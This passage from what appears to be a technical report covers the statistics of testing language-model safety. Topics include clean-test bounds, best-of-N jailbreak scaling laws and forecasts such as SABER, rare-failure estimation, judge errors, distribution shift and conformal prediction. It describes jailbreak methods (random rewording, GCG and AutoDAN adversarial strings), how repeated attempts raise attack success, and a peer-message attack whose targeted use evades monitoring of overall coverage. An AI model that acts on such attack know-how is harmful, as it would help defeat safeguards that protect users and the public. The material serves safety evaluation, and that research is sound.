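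The true rate may be far below the developer's limit, but the test can't show that. If the developer wants to state with 95% confidence that a deployment has less than a 5% chance of any failure, the 3,000 clean draws are enough for a deployment of only 51 draws. A deployment of a million draws would require about 58 million clean test draws. This matters less for harms that might be tolerable occasionally, such as a rude answer, than for harms where a single failure is unacceptable, such as a usable plan for a biological weapon.

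### One request, many attempts

The formula above applies when every draw brings a new random prompt. Someone who wants one particular answer sends the same request repeatedly, and p alone does not determine how often that works. Testers measure this with the attack success rate at N (ASR@N), the share of harmful requests for which at least one of N attempts succeeds. An attempt can include a random rewording, so in this section r(x) is the chance that one attempt at request x succeeds, averaged over the rewordings. If the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of N succeeds is 1 − (1 − r(x))^N, and ASR@N is the average of this chance over all requests.

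The two imaginary models from the beginning show how much the spread of r(x) matters. Both have p = 0.1%, but ASR@1000 is 63% for the one that fails equally often on every request and 0.1% for the one that always fails on a few. Repeating a request helps an attacker against the first model but not the second, where any request that doesn't succeed on the first attempt never will.

These two cases are the extremes for a given average rate p. ASR@N is highest when all requests are equally easy to break, because 1 − (1 − r)^N rises more and more slowly as r grows. It can't be lower than p, because more attempts can't hurt the attacker. With p = 0.1%, ASR@1000 therefore lies between 0.1% and 63%. A developer who has shown only that p is below 0.1% on a set of harmful requests can conclude only that ASR@1000 is below 63%.

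A model with a higher failure rate can even be safer against persistent attackers. If a third model always fails on 0.5% of requests and never on the rest, its failure rate is five times the first model's, but its ASR@1000 is still 0.5%. Real models lie between these extremes. In the repeated sampling described earlier, Angell and colleagues found many requests with low but nonzero failure rates.

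### Why the success rate follows a power law

Best-of-N jailbreaking turns persistence into an attack. A program rewords a refused request at random, for instance by scrambling letters and switching capitals, and keeps trying until one version works. *Best-of-N Jailbreaking* (2024) reports a simple pattern in how success grows with the number of attempts:

−log(ASR@N) = a · N^(−b)

The constants a and b differ between models and kinds of input. The researchers fitted the curve to small runs and used it to forecast runs ten times as large. Once most requests have broken, −log(ASR@N) is close to 1 − ASR@N, so under the formula the share of requests still unbroken falls roughly as a power of N.

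A power law is a surprisingly slow decline, because the chance that all N attempts fail on any single request is (1 − r)^N, which falls exponentially. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) attributes the slow decline to the mix of success rates across requests. The share of requests still unbroken after N attempts is roughly the share with success rates below 1/N, because most requests with rates well above 1/N have broken by then and most with rates well below it have not. If very low rates are common enough, this share shrinks only as a power of N. The instruction-tuned Llama 3 8B had too few requests with very low rates, and its results did not follow a power law.

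### SABER: forecasting 1,000 attempts from 100

*Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (Feng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) turns this explanation into a forecasting method called SABER. The method assumes that success rates follow a beta distribution across requests, with density proportional to r^(α−1) · (1 − r)^(β−1). The power law then follows in four steps.

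1. For a request with success rate r, all N attempts fail with probability (1 − r)^N.
2. Multiplying the beta density by (1 − r)^N only raises the exponent of (1 − r) by N, which is the same as replacing β with β + N. The average of (1 − r)^N over all requests is therefore B(α, β + N) / B(α, β), where B is the constant that makes a beta density integrate to 1.
3. In terms of the gamma function Γ, which extends factorials to fractions, this gives 1 − ASR@N = [Γ(α + β)/Γ(β)] · [Γ(β + N)/Γ(α + β + N)].
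4. As N grows, the second bracket approaches N^(−α), so 1 − ASR@N ≈ C · N^(−α), with C = Γ(α + β)/Γ(β).

The exponent α depends on how many requests have success rates near zero. When α is 1, ten times as many attempts reduce the share of requests still unbroken to a tenth. When α is 0.5, the same reduction takes 100 times as many attempts. Risk grows slowly when α is small, although one passage of the paper states the reverse.

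In practice, the tester makes n attempts at each request, estimates α from the number of successes, and starts the forecast from the measured ASR@n:

ASR@N ≈ 1 − (1 − ASR@n) · (n/N)^α

Feng and colleagues tested this on 159 harmful requests from HarmBench. They combined two models (Llama-3.1-8B and GPT-4.1-mini), two judges and three attacks. One attack was random rewording, and the other two used language models trained to write jailbreaks. They made 10,000 attempts at each request to measure ASR@1000 accurately, then predicted it from a random 100 of those attempts.

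For comparison, they used a naive forecast that treats each request's observed success rate as its true rate. It predicts that a request with no successes in 100 attempts will never succeed. But a request with a true rate of 0.5% fails in all 100 attempts 61% of the time, and almost always succeeds at least once in 1,000. The naive forecasts were off by 12.04 percentage points on average, and SABER's by 1.66. The paper's introduction gives SABER's error as 1.25, but the abstract gives 1.66, which matches the average of the 12 results in the main table.

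Nine of the 12 SABER forecasts were too low and two were too high. The largest error was for random rewording against GPT-4.1-mini, where SABER predicted 82.5% under one judge and the measured value was 88.6%. The beta distribution passed a statistical check in nine of the 12 combinations. Feng and colleagues acknowledge that SABER tends to underestimate, which is the more dangerous error for a safety forecast.

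One of the paper's two extensions to the basic law allows for requests that never break. A beta distribution implies that every request breaks eventually. If a share π of requests never breaks, for example because a filter always blocks them, ASR@N levels off at 1 − π. A hundred attempts can hardly distinguish a request that never breaks from one that breaks once in 100,000 attempts, so the data provide little evidence about where the curve levels off.

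The other extension compares an attacker who repeats one random request with one who picks a new request each time. With values fitted to random rewording against GPT-4.1-mini, the average success rate per attempt is about 15%. After 20 attempts, the attacker who changes requests has a 96% chance of at least one success, compared with 60% for the attacker who repeats one. Changing requests helps because the attacker doesn't get stuck on a resistant one.

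### Rankings that reverse

Because attacks differ in α as well as in their average success rate, the best attack for one attempt may not be the best for a thousand. Against GPT-4.1-mini, the fitted average success rate per attempt was about 27% for ADV-LLM, one of the trained attack models, and 15% for random rewording. By 15 attempts, random rewording was ahead, and at 1,000 attempts it had succeeded on 92.6% of the requests, compared with 75.2% for ADV-LLM. The fitted α was 0.37 for random rewording and 0.16 for ADV-LLM, which succeeds quickly on some requests and almost never on others.

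A developer who tests with one attempt per request would therefore consider the trained attack the greater threat. Feng and colleagues suggest also reporting how many attempts an attacker needs to break a given share of requests. Breaking 95% of requests to the Llama model with random rewording took 484 attempts per request, and SABER predicted 466 using data from 200 attempts per request.

### Whether the power law lasts

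Halder, Banerjee and Pehlevan (2026), in *Jailbreak Scaling Laws for Large Language Models*, argue that a strong enough attack replaces the power law with a much faster decline. What matters is the most resistant request. Write r_min for the lowest success rate that any request approaches. Under their assumptions, the unbroken share for large N is roughly

constant · (1 − r_min)^N · N^(−ν)

where ν is larger when fewer requests are close to the most resistant. If some requests are almost perfectly safe, r_min is zero, the exponential factor disappears, and a power law remains. If even the most resistant request breaks with some fixed probability, the exponential factor takes over.

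They tested this by adding adversarial strings to harmful requests. One method, GCG, searches for a string of tokens that makes a model more likely to comply. For a small Llama model without such a string, most requests had a success rate very close to zero. With the string, the lowest success rate was about 10%. At that rate, no more than 0.5% of requests can fail on all of 50 attempts. Longer strings made this share fall faster, and AutoDAN, another method for generating them, gave similar results. A commercial GPT model still followed a power law under attack.

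*Escaping Alignment* (Biroli, 2026) disputes both the fixed exponent and this explanation of the exponential decline. Its experiments used 400 harmful requests and up to 10,000 random variations of each, mostly made by adding noise to the numbers that represent the prompt inside the model. The exponent rose from 0.1 at two attempts to above 2 at a few hundred, without settling at a fixed value.

The decline eventually became exponential, but Biroli attributes this to the size of the test set. After enough attempts, the hardest of the 400 requests to break accounts for nearly all of the remaining unbroken share, and its chance of surviving falls exponentially. The change came later in larger random subsets of the 400. An exponential decline on a finite list is therefore weak evidence that no harder requests exist outside it. The argument of Halder and colleagues about r_min could still hold,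 but r_min is very hard to measure because a longer list can always contain a more resistant request.

Biroli replaces the beta distribution with one in which the logarithms of the success rates are roughly normal. This distribution has fewer requests with extremely low rates, so the exponent keeps growing slowly. Fitted to at most 100 variations per request, it predicted the share of requests still unbroken after up to 10,000 variations, and was typically off by a factor of 1.2 for two small Qwen models. SABER's beta distribution was typically off by factors of 1.7 and 1.9. The two distributions fit about equally well at first, and for the smaller model their forecasts were equally accurate up to about 300 attempts, so a tester can't use a good fit to a small test to decide which forecast to trust at 10,000.

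An attacker can also sample several outputs for each variation. In Biroli's model, each extra output at first counts as much as a new variation, but extra outputs add less as their number per variation approaches about eight for the larger of the two Qwen models. A tester who samples only one output per variation may therefore overestimate the effort an attacker needs.

### False alarms accumulate too

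The judge examines every attempt, so its mistakes also accumulate. If a model never produces anything harmful but the judge wrongly flags 0.1% of its outputs, the measured ASR@1000 will be about 63%. An error rate that hardly affects a test with one attempt per request can therefore account for most of the apparent successes in a test with thousands of attempts per request.

Biroli's experiments suggest this is a practical problem. On the same outputs, one automated judge flagged 4.4% as harmful and another flagged 0.3%. People who checked a sample of 500 outputs without seeing the verdicts agreed with only 14% of the first judge's flags and 79% of the second's. Under the stricter labels, up to 43 of the 400 requests remained unbroken after 10,000 attempts. In SABER's test against the Llama model, random rewording broke either 88% or 98% of the requests within 1,000 attempts, depending on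 the judge.

A claim that attackers will succeed on most requests therefore needs a check of the flagged outputs themselves.

### Forecasting the worst prompt

Best-of-N forecasts cover repeated attempts at the same requests. A deployed model also receives a huge number of different prompts, and the most dangerous one was probably not in the test. Suppose a tester draws 900 prompts and deployment brings 90,000 more from the same distribution. Each of the 90,900 prompts is equally likely to be the worst, so there is about a 99% chance that the worst one appears in deployment and that the test did not directly measure how bad it is.

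Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, estimate this by extending the trend among the worst prompts in the test.

1. They draw between 100 and 1,000 test prompts and estimate r(x), the chance of the bad behavior, for each one.
2. They convert each estimate into a score, −log(−log r), which rises as r rises.
3. They take the ten highest scores and plot each against the logarithm of the share of test prompts that score at least as high.
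4. They fit a straight line through the ten points, extend it to a share of 1/n for a deployment of n prompts, and convert the resulting score back into a probability.

The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the study of the largest values in a sample. For a wide range of distributions, the maximum of many independent draws tends towards one of three distributions. Jones and colleagues assume that the maximum score tends towards the Gumbel distribution. In its upper tail, the logarithm of the share above a given score falls along a straight line. They justify the choice partly by analogy with the scaling laws that relate a model's training effort to its accuracy, and partly by how well it works.

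As a hypothetical example, suppose one test prompt in 100 has an r of at least 10^(−8), and one in 1,000 has an r of at least 10^(−6). The size of the exponent falls from 8 to 6, a factor of 0.75, and the fitted line implies the same factor for every further tenfold increase in the number of prompts. It becomes 4.5 at one prompt in 10,000 and about 3.4 at one in 100,000. The forecast rate for the worst of 100,000 prompts is then about 0.04%, more than 400 times the highest rate typically found among 1,000 prompts.

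Jones and colleagues tested the method on questions about ten dangerous chemicals and nine topics in biological weapons and dangerous pathogens. A language model with no safety training against harmful requests wrote 100,000 prompts for each question from fixed instructions. They mostly measured the probability that the tested model would write one specific sentence containing the answer, because computing it takes only a single forward pass. They then made forecasts from a small test set and compared them with the results of the worst prompts in much larger sets.

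Forecasts from 900 prompts to 90,000 were within a factor of ten of the true value 86% of the time, compared with 72% over all combinations of test and deployment size. Some misses were very large, since the average error on a logarithmic scale corresponds to a factor of about 50. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fits a distribution to all the test prompts instead of only the ten worst.

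Counting only one exact sentence misses outputs that give the same information in other words. In a smaller experiment on Claude 3.5 Haiku, Jones and colleagues therefore sampled at least 100 outputs per prompt and checked whether a telltale keyword appeared anywhere. The average error fell to a factor of about 1.5. In 75% of cases, the forecasts correctly predicted whether any prompt would produce the keyword in more than half of its outputs. For system prompts that might lead a model to choose power-seeking answers to multiple-choice questions, the method's average error was five percentage points.

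The same line gives a forecast for ordinary use, in which each prompt arrives once. If the n prompts have rates r(x_1), …, r(x_n), the chance of at least one failure is

1 − (1 − r(x_1)) · (1 − r(x_2)) · … · (1 − r(x_n))

Jones and colleagues found that the probability of at least one failure across many prompts can be high even if no single prompt has a high failure rate, because the small probabilities add up.

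All these forecasts assume that test and deployment prompts come from the same distribution, and that attackers don't change their prompts in response to the model's answers. Jones and colleagues say that real attackers may do so, and a later section covers that case. The line is fitted to ten points, so a different random test set can move it considerably, and even a test of 1,000 prompts may be too small to reach the part of the tail where the straight line holds.

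### RARETRAP: searching for rare failures

RARETRAP, the search through random token strings by Eshra and colleagues described earlier, estimates small rates without assuming the shape of the tail. For Claude Sonnet 4.6 at high reasoning effort, the cutoff for response length rose from 878 tokens to 1,719, then to 8,118 and finally to the target of 20,000. The same number of direct draws, 3,700, would have found about one response that long on average, too few for a precise estimate.

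The paper's abstract says that RARETRAP can estimate a probability with as few as 200 evaluations, but this applies only to common failures. If at least 20 of the first 200 strings cause the behavior, the researchers report the observed share and stop without searching for rare cases. This happened in 16 of the 40 settings with open models. The other settings took between 1,900 and 3,700 evaluations.

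A rate from RARETRAP can be used like any other p when each attempt uses a fresh string. At GPT-5.4's estimated rate of 1.3%, the chance of at least one runaway response reaches 50% after 53 random strings. At Claude Sonnet 4.6's 0.03%, that takes about 2,100. The open models in the study always chose the most likely token, so in theory each string either always causes a runaway response or never does. As with the imaginary model whose failures are concentrated on a few requests, an attacker would gain nothing by resending a string that failed the first time.

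Eshra and colleagues claim accuracy only for the range of probabilities that they also checked by direct sampling. Estimates of much smaller probabilities could be wrong if the search misses a group of harmful strings that look nothing like the ones it started from.

### What a guarantee would take

The forecasts in this section go beyond what their tests observed directly, or reach it by a search that might miss some failures:

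| Method | What it estimates | Main assumption | Result when checked |
|---|---|---|---|
| SABER | ASR@1000 from 100 attempts per request | Success rates follow a beta distribution | Off by 1.7 percentage points on average |
| Biroli | Unbroken share at up to 10,000 attempts, from 100 | Logarithms of success rates are roughly normal | Typically off by a factor of 1.2 |
| Jones and colleagues | Worst of 10,000 to 90,000 prompts, from 100 to 1,000 | Scores of the worst prompts follow a straight line | Within a factor of ten 72% of the time |
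| RARETRAP | Rate of a rare failure | The search reaches all kinds of failing prompts | Agreed with direct sampling in four settings |

These methods don't limit how often they are wrong, whereas a PAC bound would be wrong in at most 5% of tests whatever the distribution of success rates. SABER's confidence intervals cover only the uncertainty in α that comes from a small sample. If success rates don't follow a beta distribution, the true ASR@N can lie outside the interval far more often than the stated confidence allows. The forecasts are still useful for deciding where to test more, especially when a direct test would cost too much.

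The developer can get a guarantee for repeated attempts by treating all the attempts at one request as a single draw, as with the ten outputs per prompt earlier. If the developer picks 299 harmful requests at random from a fixed distribution and makes 1,000 attempts at each, the test takes 299,000 outputs. If no attempt succeeds, the developer can use the clean-test formula to conclude with 95% confidence that ASR@1000 is below 1% for that distribution and that way of generating attempts.

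With 100 attempts per request, the test takes 29,900 outputs and shows that ASR@100 is below 1%. The developer can extend this limit to 1,000 attempts without assuming any distribution of success rates. A thousand attempts are ten blocks of 100, and for a given ASR@100, the chance that at least one block succeeds is highest when all requests are equally easy to break. ASR@1000 is therefore below 1 − 0.99^10, or 9.6%. Given the same clean data, SABER would fit a success rate of zero and forecast that no attempt will succeed.

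## When deployment differs from the test

Suppose the developer's test was sound and the model then goes into a new product. The product attracts different users and gives the model hidden instructions and a search tool. The 0.1% limit still holds for the test conditions, but the failure rate in deployment, q, may be higher.

### Changed prompts and changed responses

The probability of a draw is the probability of the prompt times the probability of the response to it, and either can change. If only the prompts change, each prompt keeps its failure rate r(x), but some prompts become more common and others rarer. *Available Guardrails* (Priye, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from a public dataset of requests that a program has to sort into categories. Requests that fit no category make up 6.25% of the evaluation data but 18.18% of the dataset's official test mixture. The same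 program will do worse on the official mixture if it handles such requests badly.

If the responses change, the same prompt gets a different r(x). This can happen because of new weights, a new temperature or anything new in the model's context, such as hidden instructions, memories of earlier chats, retrieved documents or messages from other agents. Most of the large errors in OpenAI's deployment simulation, described earlier, were of this kind.

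A developer can notice changed prompts by reading deployment traffic, but can't tell from the prompts alone whether the responses have changed. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify*, prove a similar result for language models that judge answers and state the probability that each is correct. They imagine two domains with identical inputs, where 25% of the answers are correct in one and 75% in the other. A method that sees only the inputs must give the same probability in both domains, so it is off by at least 25 percentage points in one of them.

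### Two bounds on the deployment failure rate

The total variation distance between two laws is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any one event. It is 0 if the laws are identical and 1 if they never produce the same outcome. Failure is an event, so its probability can't differ by more than this distance:

q ≤ p + TV(P, Q)

*Beyond Distribution Matching* (2026) uses the same one-line proof to carry a guarantee from one distribution to another. The distance between the prompt distributions is enough if only the prompts have changed, but if the responses have changed too, the developer needs the distance between the joint distributions of prompts and responses. *Distilling Safe LLM Systems via Soft Prompts for On Device Settings* (2026) applies the inequality to two systems that answer the same prompt. Its bound is twice the distance because it allows scores from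 −1 to 1, but a pass-or-fail verdict doesn't need the factor of two.

The other bound uses a density ratio cap, a number κ such that no set of prompts is more than κ times as likely under Q as under P. If the model responds to each prompt as it did in the test, then

q = Σ Q(x) · r(x) ≤ Σ κ · P(x) · r(x) = κp

If p is 0.1%, a distance of 0.05 gives a limit of 5.1%, and a κ of 100 gives a limit of 10%. Neither bound can be improved without more information, because the deployment rate can reach both. It reaches 5.1% if 5% of traffic moves from prompts that never fail to prompts that always fail, and 10% if the failing prompts become 100 times as common.

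If κ is 100, the developer can bring the deployment limit back down to 0.1% by testing more, since about 300,000 clean draws would show that p is below 0.001%. But if the developer knows only that the distance is at most 0.05, no number of test draws can bring the limit below 5%.

Which bound is better depends on the change. Suppose the new product serves only half of the old traffic, say the half in English. The remaining prompts become twice as common, so κ is 2 and the bound using κ gives a limit of 0.2%. The distance is 0.5, so the bound using distance gives a useless limit of 50.1%.

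The reverse happens when a new source of prompts appears. Suppose 1% of deployment traffic comes from a new source on which the model fails half the time, and the rest is unchanged. The failure rate becomes

0.99 × 0.1% + 0.01 × 50% ≈ 0.6%

This is six times the developer's limit, and about five in six of the failures come from 1% of the traffic. If the new source sends prompts that never occurred under P, no finite κ exists. The distance is still at most 0.01, which gives a limit of 1.1%. The developer can calculate this limit by counting the share of traffic from the new source, without analyzing any text. But the limit holds only if the other 99% of traffic has stayed the same, which is much harder to check.

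### Why the distance and κ are hard to measure for text

*Statistical Foundations of LLM-based A/B Testing* (2026) lists several ways to estimate total variation distance. The simplest compares how often each outcome occurs in two samples. This fails for prompts because long ones rarely repeat word for word. Two samples of 3,000 prompts from the same traffic might have none in common, and the estimated distance would then be 1 although the true distance is 0.

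Another way to estimate the distance between the test and deployment distributions is to train a classifier to tell their prompts apart. Suppose that on new data it labels 60% of the deployment prompts and 55% of the test prompts as "deployment". Apart from sampling error, the distance is then at least 0.05. It could be much larger, because a better classifier might find a bigger difference, so this method doesn't give the upper limit on the distance that the bound on q needs.

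The classifier also has to be checked on data it was not trained on. In *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers*, Leong (2026) randomly split one set of harmless prompts into groups of 300 and 200, with each prompt represented by 768 numbers. Although no difference existed between the groups, a simple classifier told them apart with 94% accuracy on its training data, but did no better than chance on held-out data.

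The ratio κ is even harder to estimate, because it depends on the set of prompts whose share has grown the most, and that set can be very rare. If some kind of prompt makes up one in a million test prompts and one in 10,000 deployment prompts, κ is at least 100. A sample of 3,000 deployment prompts would contain none of them 74% of the time.

When the responses change, the distance can also be large for harmless reasons. If new hidden instructions make the model open every answer with a greeting it never used before, the distance between the old and new outputs is 1, even if the failure rate is the same. The developer could avoid this by comparing only the verdicts, but that distance is just the difference between p and q, and measuring it requires a new test.

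### Conformal prediction

The developer's test measures the failure rate of a finished system. Conformal prediction, another way to get a guarantee from a sample, starts with a target failure rate and uses the sample to choose a threshold that meets it. On a multiple-choice question, for example, it returns a set of answers that contains the correct one with a chosen probability, called the coverage.

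Suppose a tester wants 90% coverage and has 99 questions with known answers.

1. The tester asks the model each question and records the probability it gives to the correct answer.
2. The tester sorts the 99 probabilities and takes the tenth lowest as the threshold. Say it is 0.42.
3. For a new question, the prediction set contains every answer to which the model gives a probability of at least 0.42.

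The set misses the correct answer only if the new question's probability falls below the threshold, which makes it one of the ten lowest among all 100 questions. If the new question is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the ranking, this happens 10% of the time. *Analyzing Uncertainty of LLM-as-a-Judge* (Sheng, Liu and colleagues, 2025) gives the general rule for n calibration examples and a permitted miss rate of α. The tester gives each example a score that is higher when the model does worse, such as one minus the probability above. With the scores ranked from lowest to highest, the threshold is the one in place (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up. Coverage is then between 1 − α and 1 − α + 1/(n + 1), where the upper bound assumes no ties.

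The argument requires that the new question be equally likely to take any place in the ranking. This holds if the 100 questions are exchangeable, meaning that reordering them doesn't change their joint distribution. Independent draws from one distribution are always exchangeable. Questions drawn without replacement from a shuffled list are also exchangeable, although each draw changes the probabilities for the rest. Exchangeability fails if the new question comes from a harder subject than the other 99, because it is then more likely to rank near the bottom.

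The 90% is also an average over possible calibration samples. With 99 independent questions, the true coverage of the threshold set from any one sample typically differs from 90% by about three percentage points. A PAC bound instead limits how often a sample leads to a false statement.

### Changing the settings after calibration

Doula and Mühlhäuser (2026), in *Auditing Conformal Prediction for Language Models Under Inference-Time Model Shift*, measured what happens when the settings change but the questions and the trained model stay the same. They tested eight small models on four benchmarks with 12 settings, which combined four temperatures with three levels of quantization (storing the model's numbers with less precision to save memory). In these tests, the temperature rescales the answer probabilities, and nothing is sampled.

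In a test on MMLU-Pro, a difficult multiple-choice benchmark, deployment always used a temperature of 0.5 and the coarsest quantization. Coverage averaged 90.2% when calibration used the same settings, but 63.9% across the other 11 combinations of settings. With the worst combination for each model, it averaged 50.8%. A low temperature concentrates probability on the model's most likely answer. When that answer is wrong, the correct one can fall below a threshold calibrated at a higher temperature.

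The size of the effect was hard to predict. On another benchmark, average coverage after mismatched calibration ranged from 79.5% to 94.6% across models. *CARE* (2026), a study of safety thresholds for medical summaries, found that changing the dataset did little damage. Its thresholds were meant to keep violations concerning omitted information at or below 15%. When the researchers moved thresholds from one dataset to another, 19 of 20 stayed within the limit, and the other reached 15.5%. The thresholds had left a wide safety margin on the original data, which absorbed much of the shift. But the formal guarantee no longer applied, and nobody could have known beforehand that the margin would be large enough.

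If the possible settings are known, Doula and Mühlhäuser suggest calibrating each one separately and using the most cautious threshold. This restored 90% coverage in nearly all of their tests but made the prediction sets larger. The developer can do the same with failure rates by testing each setting and publishing the highest limit. This needs no union bound, because the published limit can be false only if the limit for the worst setting is false. For 12 settings and a limit of 0.1%, the developer needs about 36,000 draws in total, all without failures.

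According to Lamb and colleagues, if the judge itself stays the same, one pass over a labeled sample of the new outputs is enough to renew the judge's own guarantee after such a change.

### Reweighting the test when the prompts change

If only the prompts have changed, and the developer knows how, the old draws are still useful. Each prompt gets a weight w(x) = Q(x)/P(x), which says how much more common it is in deployment than in the test. Then

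q = Σ Q(x) · r(x) = Σ P(x) · w(x) · r(x)

so the weighted average over test prompts equals the deployment failure rate. This requires every prompt that can occur in deployment to have had some chance of appearing in the test.

In the dataset that Priye and colleagues used, requests that fit no category get a weight of 18.18/6.25, or 2.9, and all others get 0.87. Suppose a model fails on 4% of the requests that fit no category and on 0.1% of the rest. Its failure rate in the evaluation data is 0.34%, and weighting the results gives the correct rate for the official mixture, 0.81%.

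If a test finds no failures, the weighted failure rate is zero whatever the weights are. To get a valid limit, the developer can keep each draw with probability w(x)/κ, where κ is the largest weight, and discard the rest. The remaining draws are an i.i.d. sample from Q. With a largest weight of 2.9, about 1,030 of the 3,000 draws remain, and the limit is 0.29%. With a largest weight of 100, only about 30 remain, and the limit is 9.5%. Knowing only κ gave a limit of 10%, so knowing every weight exactly hardly improves it.

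Tibshirani and colleagues introduced the corresponding method for conformal prediction in 2019. The tester weights each calibration example when setting the threshold. If a new prompt is far more typical of deployment than of the calibration data, the method may return every possible answer, which is valid but useless.

Priye and colleagues measured how such a repair affected a program that answers only when it is confident and aims to be right at least 90% of the time. When requests that fit no category rose to 30% of traffic, its accuracy fell to 75.3%. Exact weights raised accuracy to 93.5%, but the program then answered only 45.5% of requests. In another experiment, the requests stayed the same but the correct outcomes changed, so the weights contained no useful information. Recalibrating with fresh labels restored accuracy to 91.3% after a change of 5%, though the program answered only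 about half as many requests as before. After a change of 10%, recalibration made it stop answering altogether.

### Estimating the weights from text

In practice, the weights for text are unknown. The usual way to estimate them is to train a classifier to tell test prompts from deployment prompts and convert its probabilities into weights. This fails when the classifier separates the two sets too well, because every test prompt then gets a weight close to zero. The usual safeguards against extreme values then make all the weights nearly equal, so the reweighted result is almost the same as the original.

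Afrin and Shihab observed this when they transferred judges between eight kinds of task, such as math and summarization. Typically, their classifier separated the two tasks perfectly, and reweighting left the judges' average error unchanged. In an artificial test where the two domains overlapped, the same procedure removed nearly all of the error that exact weights would have removed. Their samples had only 24 texts from one task and 16 from the other, which partly explains the perfect separation.

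Leong found the same collapse in three of four safety classifiers. Compressing each prompt's representation from thousands of numbers to 32 made the weights informative again for two of them. On a set of public jailbreaks, coverage rose from 55.5% to 88.5% for Llama Guard and from 69% to 89.5% for ShieldGemma. This is weak evidence that reweighting itself works, because all of the calibration prompts were harmless and all of the new ones were harmful. The correct labels therefore changed along with the prompts, which the theory doesn't cover.

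*Domain-Shift-Aware Conformal Prediction for Large Language Models* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2026) considers it infeasible to estimate the weights from raw text. The method first converts each prompt into 384 numbers that represent its meaning, so that prompts about similar things get similar numbers.

1. A classifier learns to tell calibration prompts from deployment prompts using these numbers, and its probabilities give the weights.
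2. The method replaces the new prompt's own weight, which can be enormous, with the largest weight among the calibration prompts. This prevents most prediction sets from growing to include every answer.
3. The weighted calibration scores give one threshold for all the deployment prompts.

They evaluated 16 open models on 17 subjects from the MMLU benchmark, calibrating on one subject and testing on another for all 272 ordered pairs. The target was 90% coverage. With standard conformal prediction, coverage fell well below 90% on some pairs for every model, and on more than half of the pairs for several models. The new method raised the median coverage of every model. It helped most where the standard method had done worst and changed little where coverage was already sufficient, but it made the prediction sets somewhat larger.

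Lin and colleagues prove that the method's coverage is at least 90% minus a gap, which depends on how much the distribution of the model's scores differs between calibration and deployment. Calculating the gap requires the correct answers to the deployment questions, which a tester doesn't have, so the tester can't work out the guaranteed coverage. The method also needs a batch of deployment prompts in advance. Lin and colleagues tested it only on multiple-choice questions.

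### When other agents agree on a wrong answer

*Conformity Breaks Conformal Prediction* (Hu and Su, 2026) studies how an attacker can change a model's responses. The model answers questions alone, and a tester uses those answers to calibrate a 90% threshold. In deployment, the model sees the same questions together with messages from other agents. The attacker controls these messages but has no access to the model's weights or the calibration data.

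In the experiments, the messages were six invented lines, each giving a named peer's answer, such as "Mary: I think this answer is (B)." Four open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters answered questions from ARC-Challenge, a science test, and TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. When all six peers agreed on a wrong answer, coverage fell from 90% to 74%. When the peers disagreed with each other or agreed on the correct answer, coverage rose to about 94%. In a larger experiment with six models and seven types of task, coverage was 70% when all the peers agreed on a wrong answer.

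One of their illustrations uses the 0.42 threshold from the earlier example. A model answering alone gives the correct option a probability of 0.55, so the prediction set contains it. After reading the peers' messages, the model gives the correct option 0.25 and the peers' wrong option 0.70. The set now contains only the wrong option, so it looks to the user like a confident prediction.

Coverage falls most on questions where the model was unsure but the set still contained the correct answer. Hu and Su looked at the tenth of questions just above the threshold, using a combined predictor that averages the four models. With peer pressure on all questions, coverage fell from 87% to 47% in this group and from 90% to 76% overall. The 47% is rough because the group held only about 15 questions in each random split, and its coverage varied by about 21 percentage points from split to split.

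Finding exactly this group requires the correct answers, which an attacker may not have. Hu and Su therefore ran a separate test in which the attacker pressured only 10% of the questions:

| How the attacker chose the questions | Coverage lost on those questions |
|---|---|
| Lowest confidence reported by the system | 40.2 points |
| Largest prediction sets | 37.9 points |
| Lowest confidence of an outside model | 36.4 points |
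| At random | 14.3 points |

When the attacker used the system's reported confidence, coverage on the chosen questions fell from 92% to 52%, while overall coverage fell only from 90.1% to 86.0%. An operator who watched the overall figure could easily miss the attack.

Wrong prediction sets matter more when a system acts on them. Hu and Su tested a published rule that has the system act on its own if the set contains a single answer and ask a person otherwise. On questions where the peers had changed a correct first choice to a wrong one, the combined predictor acted on the wrong answer 12% of the time, compared with 71% for Qwen2.5-32B, the largest model tested.

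With a separate threshold for each model, coverage under pressure was 61% for the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model and 90% for Gemma. The two had been about equally confident when answering alone, so a tester can't identify the vulnerable model without applying pressure.

Reweighting can't fix this failure. A question's weight is its probability in deployment divided by its probability in calibration, and each question is equally likely in both, so every weight is 1. Knowing which questions the attacker would choose wouldn't change the weights.

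The tester could instead treat the peers' messages as part of the prompt, which turns the attack into a change of prompts. But the model answered alone during calibration, so prompts with peer messages had probability zero and their weights are infinite. Calibrating with some peer messages would avoid the infinite weights, but the weights would still require a fixed distribution Q for the messages in deployment. But the attacker writes those messages and can change them after seeing any estimate the tester makes.

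Hu and Su restored coverage to 90%, and raised it to 84% in the vulnerable group, by calibrating on answers given under the same kind of pressure. They point out that this requires knowing in advance which questions the attacker will pressure. A cautious operator could use the new threshold for every question, but it would still reflect only the kind of messages in the calibration data. The new threshold also makes the system much less useful. It fell from a probability of 0.103 to 0.009, so the average prediction set grew from 2.4 to 3.1 of the four options. Under the rule for acting alone, the system then handled 3.6% of questions without asking a person, compared with 44.6% before the attack.

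## Attackers who adapt to the system

Suppose the model, its settings and its ordinary traffic all stay the same after the developer's test, but one user is determined to get a harmful answer. The failure rate on ordinary traffic is still below 0.1%, but this user may succeed every time, because the limit applies to prompts drawn from P and the user chooses prompts in another way.

### The average prompt and the worst prompt

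The failure rate p averages r(x) over all prompts, but an attacker's success depends on the highest r(x) among the prompts they can find.

A limit on p does restrict r(x) for common prompts. Since p is the sum of P(x) · r(x) over all prompts, no single term can be larger than p, so

r(x) ≤ p / P(x)

If a prompt makes up 1% of traffic and the overall failure rate p is below 0.1%, the model fails on that prompt less than 10% of the time. If the prompt makes up less than 0.1% of traffic, as almost any prompt longer than a greeting does, the model could fail on it every time and p could still be below 0.1%.

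The test therefore puts an upper bound on the total probability, under P, of all the prompts on which the model always fails, but an attacker needs only one such prompt.

### A flaw behind a 40-bit string

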